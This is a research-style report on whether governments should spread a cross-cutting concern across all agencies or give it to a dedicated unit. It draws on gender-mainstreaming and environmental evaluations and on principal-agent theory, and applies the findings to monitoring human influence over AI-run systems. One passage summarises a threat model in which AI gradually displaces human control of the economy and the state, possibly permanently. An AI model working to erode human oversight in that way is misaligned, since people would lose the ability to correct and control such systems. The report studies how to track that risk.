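# Mainstreaming a Cross-Cutting Concern Across Agencies or Giving It a Dedicated Unit: The Evidence, and What It Implies for Tracking Human Influence over AI-Run Systems

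## What does it mean to mainstream a concern, and what is a dedicated unit?

A cross-cutting concern is an aim or problem that depends on the work of many government agencies but is the core task of none of them. Gender equality is a standard example. Tax rules, bus routes and pension formulas can all affect women and men differently, but equality is not the main job of a tax office or transport ministry. The environment is another example, because much of the pressure on it comes from farming, energy, transport and industry, and the departments in charge of those sectors answer mainly for food, electricity, roads and jobs.

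A government can act on a cross-cutting concern in two main ways. It can make the concern part of every agency's ordinary work, which officials call mainstreaming, or give it to a dedicated unit, meaning an office, agency or commission whose main job is that concern. Some governments take a combined approach, keeping a unit while also placing duties on every agency. *The Welsh Government's use of policy tools for mainstreaming equalities* (Smith, 2021) traces the difficulty of handling such concerns to the fact that governments usually respond to new problems by specialising. Specialised departments cope badly with problems that cross their boundaries. A dedicated unit is also a specialised department. It can gather people with the knowledge and time to work on the concern, but it does not draw up other departments' budgets, such as the one for transport.

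### What mainstreaming asks of an agency

Scholars often cite the definition of mainstreaming in the Council of Europe's *Gender mainstreaming* (2004), which first appeared in 1998. Eight specialists, brought together in 1995 by the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, defined it as reworking policy processes so that a gender equality perspective enters all policies, at all levels and stages, "by the actors normally involved in policy-making". Under this definition, the people who already write education policy or plan railways do the work, and equality experts help them. The specialists explained that an equality office starts from a problem, such as unequal pay, and designs a policy for it, while mainstreaming starts from an existing policy and changes how officials make it. They expected mainstreaming to be slower and to last longer.

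Other definitions require less, or at least have a different emphasis. The United Nations Economic and Social Council's 1997 definition, reproduced in Risby and Todd (2011), *Mainstreaming Gender Equality*, begins with "assessing the implications for women and men of any planned action", then adds that the concerns of both should be part of design, implementation and evaluation. An agency short of time can stop after the assessment. The Council of Europe's specialists had noticed this risk. They complained that many definitions reduce mainstreaming to a single tool, such as screening proposals, and then treat the tool as the goal.

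A duty on every agency can also be stronger or weaker. In *Mainstreaming international governance*, a study of the European Union, Pollack and Hafner-Burton (2010) distinguish hard incentives, which are precise, binding and enforceable, from soft ones, which rely on guidance, training and persuasion. Tying an official's promotion to successful mainstreaming would be a hard incentive, a training day is a soft one, and publishing the names of leading and lagging departments is somewhere in between. One common soft arrangement is the focal point, a staff member in an ordinary department who acts as its contact for the concern, often on top of other duties.

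Environmental policy integration applies the same idea to the environment. Runhaar, Wilk and colleagues, in *Policy Integration*, define it as bringing environmental concerns and objectives into areas such as energy, transport and agriculture, rather than pursuing them through environmental policy alone. Pollack and Hafner-Burton treat "integration" and "mainstreaming" as synonyms, and for most purposes they are.

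Scholars of the environment disagree about how much weight a mainstreamed concern should have. On a weak reading, officials must weigh environmental aims against others and may decide against them. On a strong reading, which William Lafferty and Eivind Hovden proposed in 2003, environmental aims have "principled priority" and the resulting policy must show it. Lafferty later clarified, with a co-author, that in a democracy this cannot mean absolute priority. Runhaar and colleagues use a scale that runs from coordination through harmonisation to prioritisation. Suppose a farm ministry pays growers by the tonne, which encourages heavy use of fertiliser. Coordination could mean keeping the payment and funding a river clean-up. Harmonisation would mean redesigning the payment so that clean water counted for as much as output. Prioritisation would mean protecting the rivers even at some cost to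 the harvest. Two evaluators with different points on this scale in mind could reach opposite verdicts on the same ministry.

### Four jobs for a dedicated unit

Dedicated units serve different purposes. Some deliver services, using their own budgets to run programmes such as loans for women farmers. Others advise by writing guidance, training staff in other departments and commenting on draft policies. Some enforce, which means they can make other bodies comply, for instance by refusing a permit, imposing a fine or going to court. Others monitor, collecting and publishing information on current conditions whether or not they have the power to change them. Statistics offices and audit offices are familiar monitoring bodies outside the fields of gender and environment.

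Real units mix these jobs. The *Platform for Action*, published by UN Women, is the closing document of the 1995 United Nations conference on women in Beijing. In it, governments gave their national offices for women the tasks of designing, carrying out, monitoring and evaluating policies, and winning support for them. Each job needs different means, so a unit can be good at one and bad at another. Delivery takes money. Advice is useful only if the unit sees other departments' plans early enough to affect them. Enforcement requires legal powers, and monitoring requires trustworthy data and the freedom to publish it.

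Most of what researchers know about mainstreaming is about delivery and policy, such as whether aid agencies built gender into their projects or energy ministries changed their plans. The question about AI is who should monitor how much say people retain over processes that AI largely runs. This difference affects how far the evidence applies to AI.

If a roads department ignores gender, its roads serve women worse, but other departments' work may go on much as before. An agency that fails to report its share of a monitoring task leaves everyone who relies on the combined data with a gap they may not know about. But monitoring requires less of an agency than a change of policy does, so it may meet less resistance. Lessons from gender and the environment are therefore relevant to the AI question, but they need some adapting.

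### Why reformers turned to mainstreaming

In the early 1970s, development agencies were criticised for leaving women out of their projects. Donors such as the World Bank and USAID, the American aid agency, then set up "women in development" units, according to Risby and Todd's review of two decades of evaluations for the African Development Bank. Kathleen Staudt wrote in 1981 that the USAID office could do little. It had a broad mandate but a programme budget of one million dollars a year or less. Its place in the structure confined it to an "exhorter role", in which it could urge colleagues to act but supplied neither technical help nor project money. It depended for data on field missions that resisted its work and were skilled at complying on paper. Many of the resulting projects were small additions to conventional ones. Most of those meant to raise women's incomes were ineffective,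 and some that brought in new technology added to women's workloads.

The USAID example covers only one office in one agency, but governments gave a similar account in Beijing. By then almost every member state had a national office for the advancement of women. The Platform for Action describes these offices as often marginal within government, with unclear mandates and not enough staff, data, money or support from political leaders.

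One explanation for that complaint is that the units may have been weak because governments gave them too little money and rank. The Platform did ask for both, including a cabinet minister in charge and a chance to influence all government policies. But the Council of Europe's specialists thought that even an equality office attached to an important ministry often had little influence over the policies that most affect people's lives, and that equality measures could hardly undo the imbalances those policies kept producing. If they were right, a unit with more money and rank would still fall short, because the other departments have to change.

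Mainstreaming was meant to address this deeper problem. The idea entered international texts after the 1985 United Nations conference on women in Nairobi. Governments there had committed themselves to a long list of strategies, which they could carry out only if the UN's organisations made them part of their ordinary work. In 1987 the UN's Commission on the Status of Women urged every UN body that had not yet done so to adopt a comprehensive equality policy and write it into its plans. The Beijing Platform then made the approach general, calling on governments to analyse the effects on women and men before taking decisions in any policy or programme. Risby and Todd describe the aim as making gender "everyone's business". According to the evaluations they reviewed, this mostly did not happen.

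These proposals kept the dedicated units. The Platform gave the national offices the central task of supporting mainstreaming across government. The Council of Europe's specialists spoke of a "twin track", reasoning that ordinary officials are not gender experts and need to draw on the knowledge of people who are. They also feared that some governments would use mainstreaming as a pretext to drop specific equality policy. The Council of Europe still calls its method a "dual approach", which combines mainstreaming with specific policies for women.

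Environmental policy took a similar path somewhat earlier. In Sweden, for example, the main concern before the 1980s was to make the environment a distinct policy field, according to *Environmental Policy Integration* (Persson, 2004). Once such fields and departments existed, their limits became visible. The European Community's first two environmental action programmes had emphasised remedies for harm to human health. In February 1983 the Council of the European Communities adopted a third programme, for 1982 to 1986 (*Resolution of the Council of the EC*, 1983). It placed great stress on prevention and on building environmental protection into other policies, especially energy, industry, agriculture and transport, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1983)721* (1983). The British environment secretary, Patrick Jenkin, told Parliament that December that the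 Commission was responsible for reflecting this priority in its proposals (Hansard, 1983). The Single European Act of 1987 wrote the aim into treaty law, making environmental protection "a component of the Community's other policies" (EU Monitor).

The reasoning was that environment departments could not address the sources of the damage. In 1987 the World Commission on Environment and Development, chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland, observed that the people responsible for protecting the environment worked in separate institutions from those who managed the economy. The European Commission was still making this point in a 2004 review (extract on EU Monitor), which said that environmental policy alone could not deliver the improvements needed because the changes had to happen within fisheries, farming, transport and energy.

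Persson reports two further observations that help explain why integration appealed and why it would meet trouble. Julia Hertin and Frans Berkhout noted that environment departments tend to join a sector's policymaking late, when their concerns look like restrictions and costs. Andrea Lenschow pointed out that the people who were blamed for environmental failure, and so looked for new solutions, were not the people who would bear the burden of those solutions. As with gender, the call for integration came with a call to keep the specialists. The Brundtland commission wanted governments to maintain and even strengthen their environmental agencies.

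### Process, outputs and outcomes

Whether mainstreaming has succeeded depends on whether one looks at process, outputs or outcomes, a distinction drawn by Pollack and Hafner-Burton. In a transport ministry, the process might include a rule that every road scheme needs an environmental assessment. The outputs are what the ministry produces, such as road plans and regulations. The outcomes are the resulting changes in the world, such as changes in air quality near the roads.

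Outcomes are what people care about most, but they are the hardest to measure. Air quality, for example, also depends on the weather, fuel prices and the decisions of other authorities, so it is weak evidence of one ministry's effort. Process is easy to observe, but even an elaborate procedure can leave decisions unchanged. Pollack and Hafner-Burton judged outputs the most reliable measure, and examined how far departments explicitly wrote their policies to address gender inequality or environmental harm. However, a well-written plan may never take effect. Risby and Todd had hoped to document results but had to scale back because agencies had seldom recorded them. The evidence on mainstreaming therefore includes much about what organisations did and rather little about what changed for anyone outside them.

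Policy evaporation is the loss of a commitment between the policy statement and the results, as it passes through budgets and projects. The article *The evaporation of gender policies in the patriarchal cooking pot* compares the typical development agency to a pot in which gender policies boil away because they threaten the agency's internal traditions and its comfortable relations with recipient governments.

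Dilution is the weakening of a concern as it spreads, so that many activities mention it and few act on it. Angela Liberatore, whose work Persson reviews, used the word for what happens when environmental aims are not given similar weight to the sector's own. It differs from evaporation, in which an agency promises gender equality, for example, and then funds nothing for it. If the policy is diluted, all of the agency's two hundred projects might include a paragraph on gender while only five do anything about it. Dilution can be harder to spot, particularly where agencies tag their own projects, scoring each for how far it serves the concern, because the scores can rise while the work stays the same.

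### Human influence over AI-run systems

An AI-run system is a process in the economy, government or culture in which AI makes or largely shapes the decisions, such as a lending market where software sets the terms of most loans. Human influence over it is people's practical ability to shape, challenge and reverse what it does. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the main reason for tracking that ability in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people steer the economy, culture and the state partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and judgement. If AI takes over the work and judgement, both kinds of influence could weaken gradually, even while the economy grows and the usual statistics look healthy. They add that a loss in one area can feed losses in others, as when companies use economic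 power to shape policy, and they call for ways to detect and quantify the process. This is an argument about what could happen, and its bleakest conclusion, a permanent loss of control that might end in extinction, is open to dispute. Even someone who doubts that conclusion may want to know whether a person refused a loan by software can get anyone to review the case. Human influence is a cross-cutting concern because it is relevant to the work of labour ministries, financial regulators, courts, broadcasting authorities and election officials, but is not the core task of any of them. The easiest way to track it would be piecemeal assignment, in which each existing agency watches the part in its own field and no body is responsible for the whole.

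## Why might a concern that is everyone's job be neglected?

Mainstreaming and piecemeal assignment both rely on people who already have a main job to find time for something else. They sometimes neglect the added duty because they do not care about it or because their managers oppose it. But economists and scholars of administration have found reasons to expect neglect even from willing officials. Hiring more sympathetic people would not remove these causes, so they matter when choosing between spreading the duty out and creating a dedicated unit.

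### When tasks compete for the same hours

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom asked why employers so often pay a fixed wage when they could pay for results. In the standard model, a worker has a single task, and her employer, who cannot observe her effort, ties her pay to some measure of output. Luck also affects the measure, and a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for bearing it. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several tasks and found that pay then also affects how she divides her attention among them. One of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while critics thought they would drill basic skills and neglect what the tests miss, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

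In the version of the model most relevant here, the worker finds an hour of effort equally burdensome whichever task she spends it on. The employer pays her αx + β, where β is a fixed salary, x is measured performance and α is the extra pay for each unit of it. With several tasks, each has its own α, and she spends her next hour on whichever task pays most for it. If one task carries a bonus and another carries none because it has no usable measure, she spends every hour on the first. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assumed that people will do a certain amount of work for the salary alone. As long as no task carries a bonus, workers do not mind how they divide those hours and will follow instructions.

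Consider an official in a transport ministry who works 40 hours a week. Her main task is getting road schemes approved on time, and each hour she spends on it earns her 10 points. The points stand for whatever she values at work, such as promotion or praise from the minister. She is also responsible for checking how the schemes affect women and men, which earns her 3 points an hour. She believes in this concern and would give it 2 hours a week even if it earned no points. (In the strict model, she would spend even those hours on roads.) She therefore spends 38 hours on roads and 2 on the concern, and earns 386 points. Each further hour she moved to the concern would lose her 7 points.

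Small increases in the reward for the concern don't change how she spends her time. If a training programme and a line in her annual appraisal raise that reward from 3 points to 6, she still loses 4 points for every hour she moves to it. Real officials would probably respond more gradually, because the thirty-eighth hour on roads is usually worth less than the first, but the example shows why mild encouragement might achieve so little.

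Her minister has three remedies. The first is to raise the reward for the concern to 10 points. She would then have no reason to prefer roads and would accept an instruction to spend, say, 10 hours on the concern. But somebody has to judge whether she used those hours well, and if the ministry counts completed forms, she will spend them completing forms. Even if the measure tracks good work, she will need extra pay for the risk when luck affects it much. In the model, that compensation is ½rα²σ², where r is her dislike of risk, α is the reward, and σ² is how much luck moves the measure. Because α is squared, raising the reward from 3 points to 10 increases the compensation about elevenfold.

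The minister could instead cut the reward for roads to 3 points, which would also leave the official willing to follow instructions. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can check whether the work finished on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without them, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality. The drawback is that less work gets done overall, because people do more than they would for their salary alone only if they are rewarded for it. The official might work 35 hours instead of 40, and road schemes would take longer.

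He could also give the concern to a colleague. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when an employer can divide tasks freely between two identical workers, the two should never share a task. One should do everything that is easy to measure, with strong rewards, and the other everything that is hard to measure, with weaker rewards and a lighter load. This is the closest the theory comes to an argument for a dedicated unit. But it costs the ministry another salary, and it works only if a colleague can do the job separately. A colleague can write a report on how a road affects bus passengers, but the person designing the road still has to use the report.

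Some evidence from business fits the model. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein studied electronics firms that could either employ their own sales staff or use independent agents, who are paid on commission. The best predictor that a firm employed its own staff was how hard it was to measure what each salesperson sold. This suggests that employers avoid strong rewards where performance is hard to measure, though it is only indirect evidence about ministries.

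### When the benefit goes to somebody else

Agencies may also neglect a concern even when they have time to spare and everyone can see who did what. Suppose ten agencies could each supply one set of data to a shared picture of, for example, how often people manage to overturn automated decisions. Supplying a set uses 1 unit of resources and produces 3 units of public benefit, but the agency itself gets only 0.3 units of that benefit, perhaps because the picture helps it to plan. Each agency would be 0.7 units worse off for supplying its data, so none does, although all ten together would produce 30 units of benefit from 10 units of resources. Even if the other nine supplied theirs, the tenth would still save 0.7 units by holding back.

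The arithmetic changes if the picture is useful only when it is complete. Suppose it is worth 30 with all ten sets and nothing with nine, and each agency again gets back a tenth of the value. An agency that is sure the other nine will deliver gains 3 by spending 1, so it supplies its data, but it holds back if it doubts even one of them. In this case the agencies need assurance more than payment, and a coordinator with no powers who publishes a list of who has delivered might be enough.

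In the original case, a government could fine agencies that don't collect the data, or pay those that do, more than 0.7 each. It could also give a central office a budget of 10 to buy all the data. If the office had to collect the data itself, as an outsider, the cost would probably be higher. At 2 a set, collection would still be worthwhile, with a benefit of 30 for a cost of 20, but above 3 a set it would not. The problems of shared benefit and competing tasks can also make each other worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that where nobody can tell who contributed what to a joint effort, rewarding people for their individual projects is dangerous, because they will shift their attention to those projects.

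### Why agencies stay with their original purpose

The legal scholar Biber (2009) argued in *Too Many Things to Do* that the model applies to government even though officials are seldom paid by results, with Congress in place of the employer and a US federal agency in place of the worker. Congress can summon the head of an agency to an unpleasant hearing, cut its budget or widen its remit, and the president can dismiss political appointees. These rewards and punishments are blunt and depend on what politicians can see. Biber therefore expects agencies to do too little about goals that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones. He thinks this can happen even if the staff are hardworking, free of industry influence and want exactly what Congress wants, because Congress cannot be sure of their motives and has to judge by what it can observe.

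Biber gives several reasons why agencies often fail to find better measures of a neglected goal, even though such measures would let them show their work. Some things are very hard to measure. A researcher in the mid-1980s estimated that tracking the yearly numbers of a single bird species in one national forest could cost more than a million dollars a year. Other measures depend on judgement. Surveys of how much federal land in Utah counted as wilderness ranged from 3.4 million to over 9 million acres. Agencies also cannot match private salaries, so they attract people committed to a mission, who may have little interest in measuring anything else. An agency that has always hired from one profession also tends, out of habit, to see new duties the way that profession does.

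Biber's main case is the US Forest Service. Laws passed in 1960 and 1976 required it to look after wildlife, recreation and scenery as well as timber. But it kept raising timber production through the late 1970s and 1980s, and it was slow to gather information on the spotted owl, although biologists had begun warning in the 1970s about the effect of logging on the bird. In a 1990 survey, the service's own employees described it as heavily focused on timber. Some of the neglect came from doing what President Reagan and the committees that set the budget asked, which was to produce more timber. Biber accepts this but thinks the foresters' training and culture also played a part. The service changed markedly after lawsuits under the Endangered Species Act, which allows citizens to sue. Logging fell and spending on wildlife research rose.

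The political scientist James Q. Wilson, whose 1989 book *Bureaucracy* Biber draws on, had found a similar narrowing at the FBI. The bureau long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings at the expense of drug distribution and organised crime. Agents could investigate and prosecute robberies and kidnappings more easily, and drug work carried a risk of corruption and scandal. But Wilson also thought a clear mission could be important for morale and performance, which implies that giving an agency more duties may harm both, even if it takes those duties seriously.

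The idea that an office follows the purpose it was built around goes back at least to 1937, when Luther Gulick, an American authority on administration, described several ways to group government workers. These included grouping by purpose, which brings together everyone providing a particular service, and by process, which brings together everyone with a particular skill. On this view, a roads department will concentrate on roads, and a government that wants somebody to pursue equality should set up an office for it. Gulick also held that nobody should have two bosses, because that leads to confusion and irresponsibility. Mainstreaming comes close to breaking that rule, since an official may answer to her department for the road and to an equality office for its effects on women.

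Cases chosen because they ended in disaster cannot establish that combining duties was to blame, though they can make it look unwise. A Cato Institute review of Christopher Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail* mentions one such case, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which had to both promote and oversee the nuclear industry. Biber points out that practically every federal agency has several goals, and that most never have a disaster of this kind.

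### The case for joint assignment

The concern and the core task often do not conflict, although all of these arguments assume that they do. An inspector who visits farms to check subsidy claims also sees the state of the streams. Suppose that four hours of visits give her knowledge that an outsider would need an hour to collect. In 40 hours of ordinary work she picks up 10 hours' worth of river monitoring, five times what the transport official gives to her concern out of conviction. The inspector still has to write down what she saw, which competes with her other work but takes far less time than a separate visit.

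Holmstrom and Milgrom's model covers tasks that help one another as well as tasks that compete. Suppose an employer can measure the core task perfectly and the concern not at all. The best reward for an hour of core work is then B₁ − dB₂, where B₁ is the value of that hour, B₂ is the value of an hour on the concern, and d is the number of hours on the concern that an extra core hour pushes out. Let B₁ be 10 and B₂ be 8. If an extra core hour pushes out half an hour on the concern, the best reward is 6, because the employer holds back to protect the concern. If core work makes the concern easier, so that an extra core hour adds half an hour on the concern, d is −0.5 and the best reward is 14, because rewarding core work also promotes the concern. Their proof that workers should not share tasks leaves out tasks that help one another, as they acknowledge, so it does not settle what to do with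 the farm inspector.

Joint assignment can also work when the tasks compete, provided that nobody has a strong reason to favour one of them. The builder on a fixed price works both carefully and punctually, and the homeowner needs only one builder. Most civil servants are on fixed salaries, so in principle a minister could tell them how to divide their time. Whether this works depends on how strongly other things, such as promotion, budgets and a sense of mission, reward the core task. Biber thinks they reward it strongly. Mainstreaming should do better in any agency where these rewards are weaker.

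Moving a concern into its own office may also change little. Simon's *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946) compares principles like Gulick's to proverbs, because nearly every one has an equally plausible opposite. Grouping workers by purpose could put the health of schoolchildren under the health department, as part of public health, while grouping them by the people they serve could put it under the school board, as part of caring for children. Simon also asked whether agricultural education should sit in a ministry of education or of agriculture. If the same well-qualified staff ran it, he could not see why their teaching would depend on the ministry, and he mocked the "mystical faith in the potency of bureau-shuffling". He wanted scholars to record who makes each decision and what influences them. Georgiou's *A Blast at the Past* contends that Simon's attack on Gulick was badly argued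 and misleading, but Simon's doubt about moving offices can still be tested against evidence.

Simon's strongest argument against dedicated units is that they may lack authority. If a city's training officer advises the police but has no power over them, Simon wrote, his specialised knowledge will be "subordinated or ignored" when he disagrees with the police chief. Biber reports a similar problem in federal agencies. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires every agency to study the environmental effects of its major actions, and many agencies hired biologists and other specialists to do this. In some agencies, the specialists ended up in side offices with little say over which projects went ahead. They could make small changes to a project but were involved too late to question it. In others, the new staff seem to have influenced decisions, especially where courts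 or the public applied pressure, and Biber calls the overall evidence ambiguous.

Giving the outsiders more power creates a different problem. Robert Kagan studied the expansion of the Port of Oakland in California, where several permitting agencies each had a narrow concern and a veto. After years of reviews and lawsuits, it was still unclear whether and how the port could dredge the bay. Separate offices also need coordinating. Biber thinks it would be "just plain silly" to have one agency for logging, another for grazing and another for recreation on the same land. Another body would have to settle their disputes, and it would face the same conflict between goals as the original agency.

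### What each account would lead one to expect

| Account | What evaluations should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competing tasks (Holmstrom and Milgrom) | Neglect is worst where agencies measure and reward the core task closely. Training and guidance alone change little. | The concern does well under strict core targets, with no reward of its own. |
| Shared benefit | Agencies hold back even cheap, easily checked contributions when others gain from them. Payment or compulsion helps. | Agencies supply such contributions in full without either. |
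| Original purpose (Gulick, Wilson, Biber) | Neglect lasts for years after the law changes. It eases when the concern gets its own office or when outsiders can block or sue. | Agencies take up conflicting new duties quickly and unprompted. |
| Decision rights (Simon) | A new office changes little unless somebody's power to decide changes too. | Moving staff into a new office is enough to bring lasting change. |
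| By-product knowledge | Spread-out duties work where staff meet the concern in their daily work. Separate units know less, or learn it late. | Outside units do as well without the agencies' help. |

Competing tasks, shared benefits and an old sense of purpose would all lead agencies to neglect a spread-out concern, so evidence of neglect would not be enough to choose between these explanations. Comparisons are more useful. Comparing two duties in the same organisation, one with hard incentives and one with soft, can test whether rewards matter. Comparing results before and after a government moves a concern from a dedicated unit to every department, or back again, could help test Simon's doubts, though governments that reorganise usually change budgets and staff at the same time.

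## What did evaluations find when gender was spread across development agencies?

Most development agencies adopted gender mainstreaming, which makes gender equality everyone's responsibility, after the 1995 Beijing conference, and their evaluation offices later assessed the results. *Lessons from Evaluations of Women and Gender Equality in Development Cooperation* (Aasen 2006), an early comparison for the Norwegian aid agency Norad, reviewed evaluations by eight organisations, including the World Bank and the British and Swedish aid agencies. Norway's own efforts had already drawn criticism. Aasen noted that evaluators elsewhere were reaching similar conclusions, so the problems seemed common to development aid in general.

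Risby and Todd's 2011 review for the African Development Bank covers a longer period, from 1990 to 2010. They searched an OECD database and the publications of individual agencies and found about 100 evaluations. They kept the 26 that looked at gender across a whole agency or theme, leaving out academic studies, evaluations of single projects, and reviews in which managers had assessed their own work. They then coded each report for four things that mainstreaming should need: committed leaders, enough money and staff, usable procedures, and incentives backed by accountability. They noted how much fieldwork each evaluation involved but did not formally grade its quality.

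The evaluations found six problems. Senior managers endorsed gender policies but did not keep supporting them. Agencies had no effective system for rewarding staff who acted on gender or holding to account those who ignored it. They also had too little money and too few specialist staff for the work. Staff adopted new procedures after each policy launch but stopped using them after a while. Monitoring was so inconsistent that results went unrecorded. Finally, newer forms of aid, such as payments directly into a government's budget, rarely addressed gender, partly because the governments receiving the money seldom asked for it.

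Evaluators stressed incentives in 20 of the 26 reports, but they had little evidence that better incentives work. Risby and Todd warn that discussion of the effects of incentives is "almost entirely hypothetical", because hardly any agency had a coherent system to evaluate. The evaluators assumed from the failures they had seen that better incentives would succeed.

### From policy to project

A new gender policy usually came with tools, such as an action plan, a handbook, a checklist, or a method for analysing how a project would affect women and men. Many of the tools were good, but few staff used them. Evaluators called the manual that Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) published in 2002 "an excellent resource document", but the DFID staff they interviewed were unfamiliar with it. In Norway, evaluators could not find Norad's gender action plan in the agency's archive.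 They learned about it from a former gender adviser and concluded that it had "died a quiet death". The policy of the Canadian aid agency, CIDA, called for gender analysis throughout its work, but evaluators found none in 23 percent of its projects and inadequate analysis in another 67 percent.

Risby and Todd give two reasons for this neglect. Nobody gained by using the tools or suffered for ignoring them, so their use depended on personal interest. Some field staff found the tools unhelpful, especially in sectors such as infrastructure, because experts at headquarters had written them with little knowledge of local conditions. Better incentives would have dealt with the first problem but might only have led staff to use unhelpful tools more often.

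After making gender the responsibility of all its staff, DFID cut back its compulsory gender training in the late 1990s and folded the subject into its other courses, reasoning that staff would learn it better alongside their technical skills. Nobody followed this up, and by 2006 evaluators reported that gender training had "effectively come to a halt". They studied three country programmes, in Bosnia-Kosovo, India and Nigeria, and found no one in those offices who could recall having had any.

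Even when staff welcomed training, the demands of their main job could keep them from acting on it. In Kenya, Swedish aid gave attention to the training of district road engineers, all of them men. The trainers said that the sessions on cross-cutting concerns were often a revelation to the engineers. But they thought it unrealistic to expect the engineers to champion these concerns, because their performance contracts were based on the quality of the roads. This case fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model more closely than most in the synthesis, though it rests on the trainers' impressions rather than on measurement.

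Staffing was thin as well. The Asian Development Bank had planned for four gender specialists but had only two from 2005 to 2008, so they trained far fewer colleagues than the policy called for. The bank had more success with specialists recruited locally in six member countries. The bank's missions and the governments there valued them, but the posts might not last because they were paid for with temporary funds.

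Many agencies relied on focal points instead. At the United Nations Development Programme these were often the most junior staff, with no job description. Norad set up a network of them in the late 1990s, but it had fallen apart by 2004. Sweden's aid agency, Sida, had focal points who knew the subject well, but evaluators found in 2002 that their embassy colleagues saw gender as the focal points' job. By contrast, DFID made all its staff responsible for gender, and its evaluators concluded that "diffused responsibility all too easily equates to no responsibility".

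The procedures that staff did follow mostly applied around project approval. The Dutch aid ministry introduced checklists in the early 1980s, dropped them in 1992, and replaced them with a screening test for new projects. Most staff saw the test as "an administrative ritual" that projects had to pass, and attention to women tended to disappear afterwards. In 2001 and 2002, Norad required its studies of private business in poor countries to cover gender. Most discussed it when describing the problem but left it out of the proposed activities.

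Once a project dropped gender, nobody monitored it, so there was nothing to report at the end. Risby and Todd think this discouraged gender work in later projects, because staff who never saw results from it had little reason to try it.

### When evaluators forgot to look

Norad (2005) reviewed evaluations of Norwegian aid from 1997 to 2004 and concluded that gender had not been a key issue in them either, although few other subjects had featured as prominently in the policies. Risby and Todd report that 38 of 63 evaluations made no reference to gender. Of 24 that did deal with it, only 12 contained information about women's needs and interests. Having a woman on the evaluation team made little difference.

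The Norwegian reviewers did not think anyone had left gender out on purpose. The projects had not included it in their design or monitoring, so evaluators had little to pick up, and their instructions already contained more questions than they could answer.

This is the evidence in the synthesis that bears most directly on who should monitor a shared concern. The evaluators only had to look and report, not redesign projects or spend money on women. That should have been the easiest part of mainstreaming, but more often than not they didn't do it. So people may neglect a monitoring duty even though it is less work.

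The Canadian agency did somewhat better. Its evaluations of ordinary projects covered gender more consistently than its routine monitoring did, and the evaluators thought this might be because the standard instructions for evaluations more often asked for it. The European Commission's guidelines only recommended covering gender, and most of its evaluations did not cover it. This compares only two agencies, but the difference suggests that a standing question in a compulsory form may get gender covered more often than general encouragement does.

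### Crowded agendas and specialists without power

All 26 evaluations mentioned leadership, and most judged it weak or unsteady. Commitment was strong around the time of the Beijing conference but had faded by the end of the 1990s. Evaluators in 16 of the reports pointed to competing priorities. Norad, for example, made women and gender equality a priority in 1997, but by the mid-2000s the UN's Millennium Development Goals, corruption, HIV/AIDS, the environment and human rights had almost entirely displaced it.

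Some of the newer priorities were also cross-cutting concerns, with their own toolkits and guidelines. Risby and Todd quote a complaint common among staff: "When you have 50 priorities, you have none." An agency that mainstreams gender, the environment, HIV and good governance together asks the same official to find time for all of them, so each new concern makes the earlier ones harder to keep up, even if the core task never changes. The theories of neglect mostly leave out this effect because they set one concern against one core task.

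Staff could usually tell that gender equality was not one of their agency's main priorities. At UNICEF, evaluators interviewed 94 people who were not gender focal points, and only 2 had gender equality among their key assignments. The World Food Programme had a system for tracking staff performance, but staff responded by repeating stock phrases from the gender policy in their reports, so often that nobody could tell who had the relevant skills. The World Bank designed an accountability system in its 2001 gender strategy but never put it into practice. The World Bank's evaluators reported similar failures of accountability in 1995, 2005 and 2010.

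Dedicated gender units did not solve the problem either. Agencies had often added specialists or created a unit without giving them power over operations. Colleagues sidelined them, and some agencies eventually closed their units. In a shorter version of the synthesis for the OECD, Risby and Todd add that colleagues often saw the specialists as internal lobbyists who did not understand the wider context. When money was tight, agencies often cut gender expertise before other areas. The World Food Programme disbanded its gender unit after several years in which staff had noticed a "prolonged quiet" about gender, and many of them took the closure as a sign that the subject mattered less.

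Simon would have expected this, since he thought advisers without authority get ignored. The cases are evidence against weak units as much as against mainstreaming. They provide little evidence about strong units, because the synthesis describes no gender unit that could overrule project managers.

Australia's aid agency, AusAID, looked like an exception. Staff used its 2001 gender action plan unevenly for years. In 2008 a new plan made monitoring and annual reviews compulsory. AusAID also made senior and middle managers directly responsible for results and increased its gender specialists from one to six. Risby and Todd treat this as the best available example of accountability. But much of their evidence comes from AusAID's own performance report, published in the year of the reform, which was too early to show whether the reform had helped women in the countries receiving aid.

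### Where gender did take hold

Agencies made progress in education and health. Staff in those fields could see how attention to girls and women improved their projects, partner governments wanted the same results, and school enrolment and maternal deaths are fairly easy to count. The synthesis cites a World Bank evaluation of 307 loans tied to policy reforms. Only 53, or 17 percent, contained even one measure for women or gender equality, and most of those were in education, health and social safety nets. The evaluators found that some completed loans of this kind had helped produce results in education and social protection in Bangladesh, Benin, Ghana, Peru and Turkey. Lasting results in other sectors were less common.

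This fits the idea that people take up a concern when it helps with their main job. A school-building programme does its job better when it gets more girls into class. A road engineer may see no such benefit in considering gender, even if doing so would make the road serve more people. But education and health also have better data than most sectors, and the Millennium Development Goals singled them out. The evaluations cannot separate the effect of these advantages from that of a good fit between gender and the core task.

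The lessons rarely spread to transport, energy or finance. Risby and Todd therefore suggested that agencies might stop trying to cover everything. Agencies could concentrate on the sectors where attention to gender was established and add others one or two at a time, or they could return to projects aimed at women, with a better analysis of the power relations around them. Either option would make mainstreaming less ambitious in order to protect what it had achieved.

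### When almost every project has a gender element

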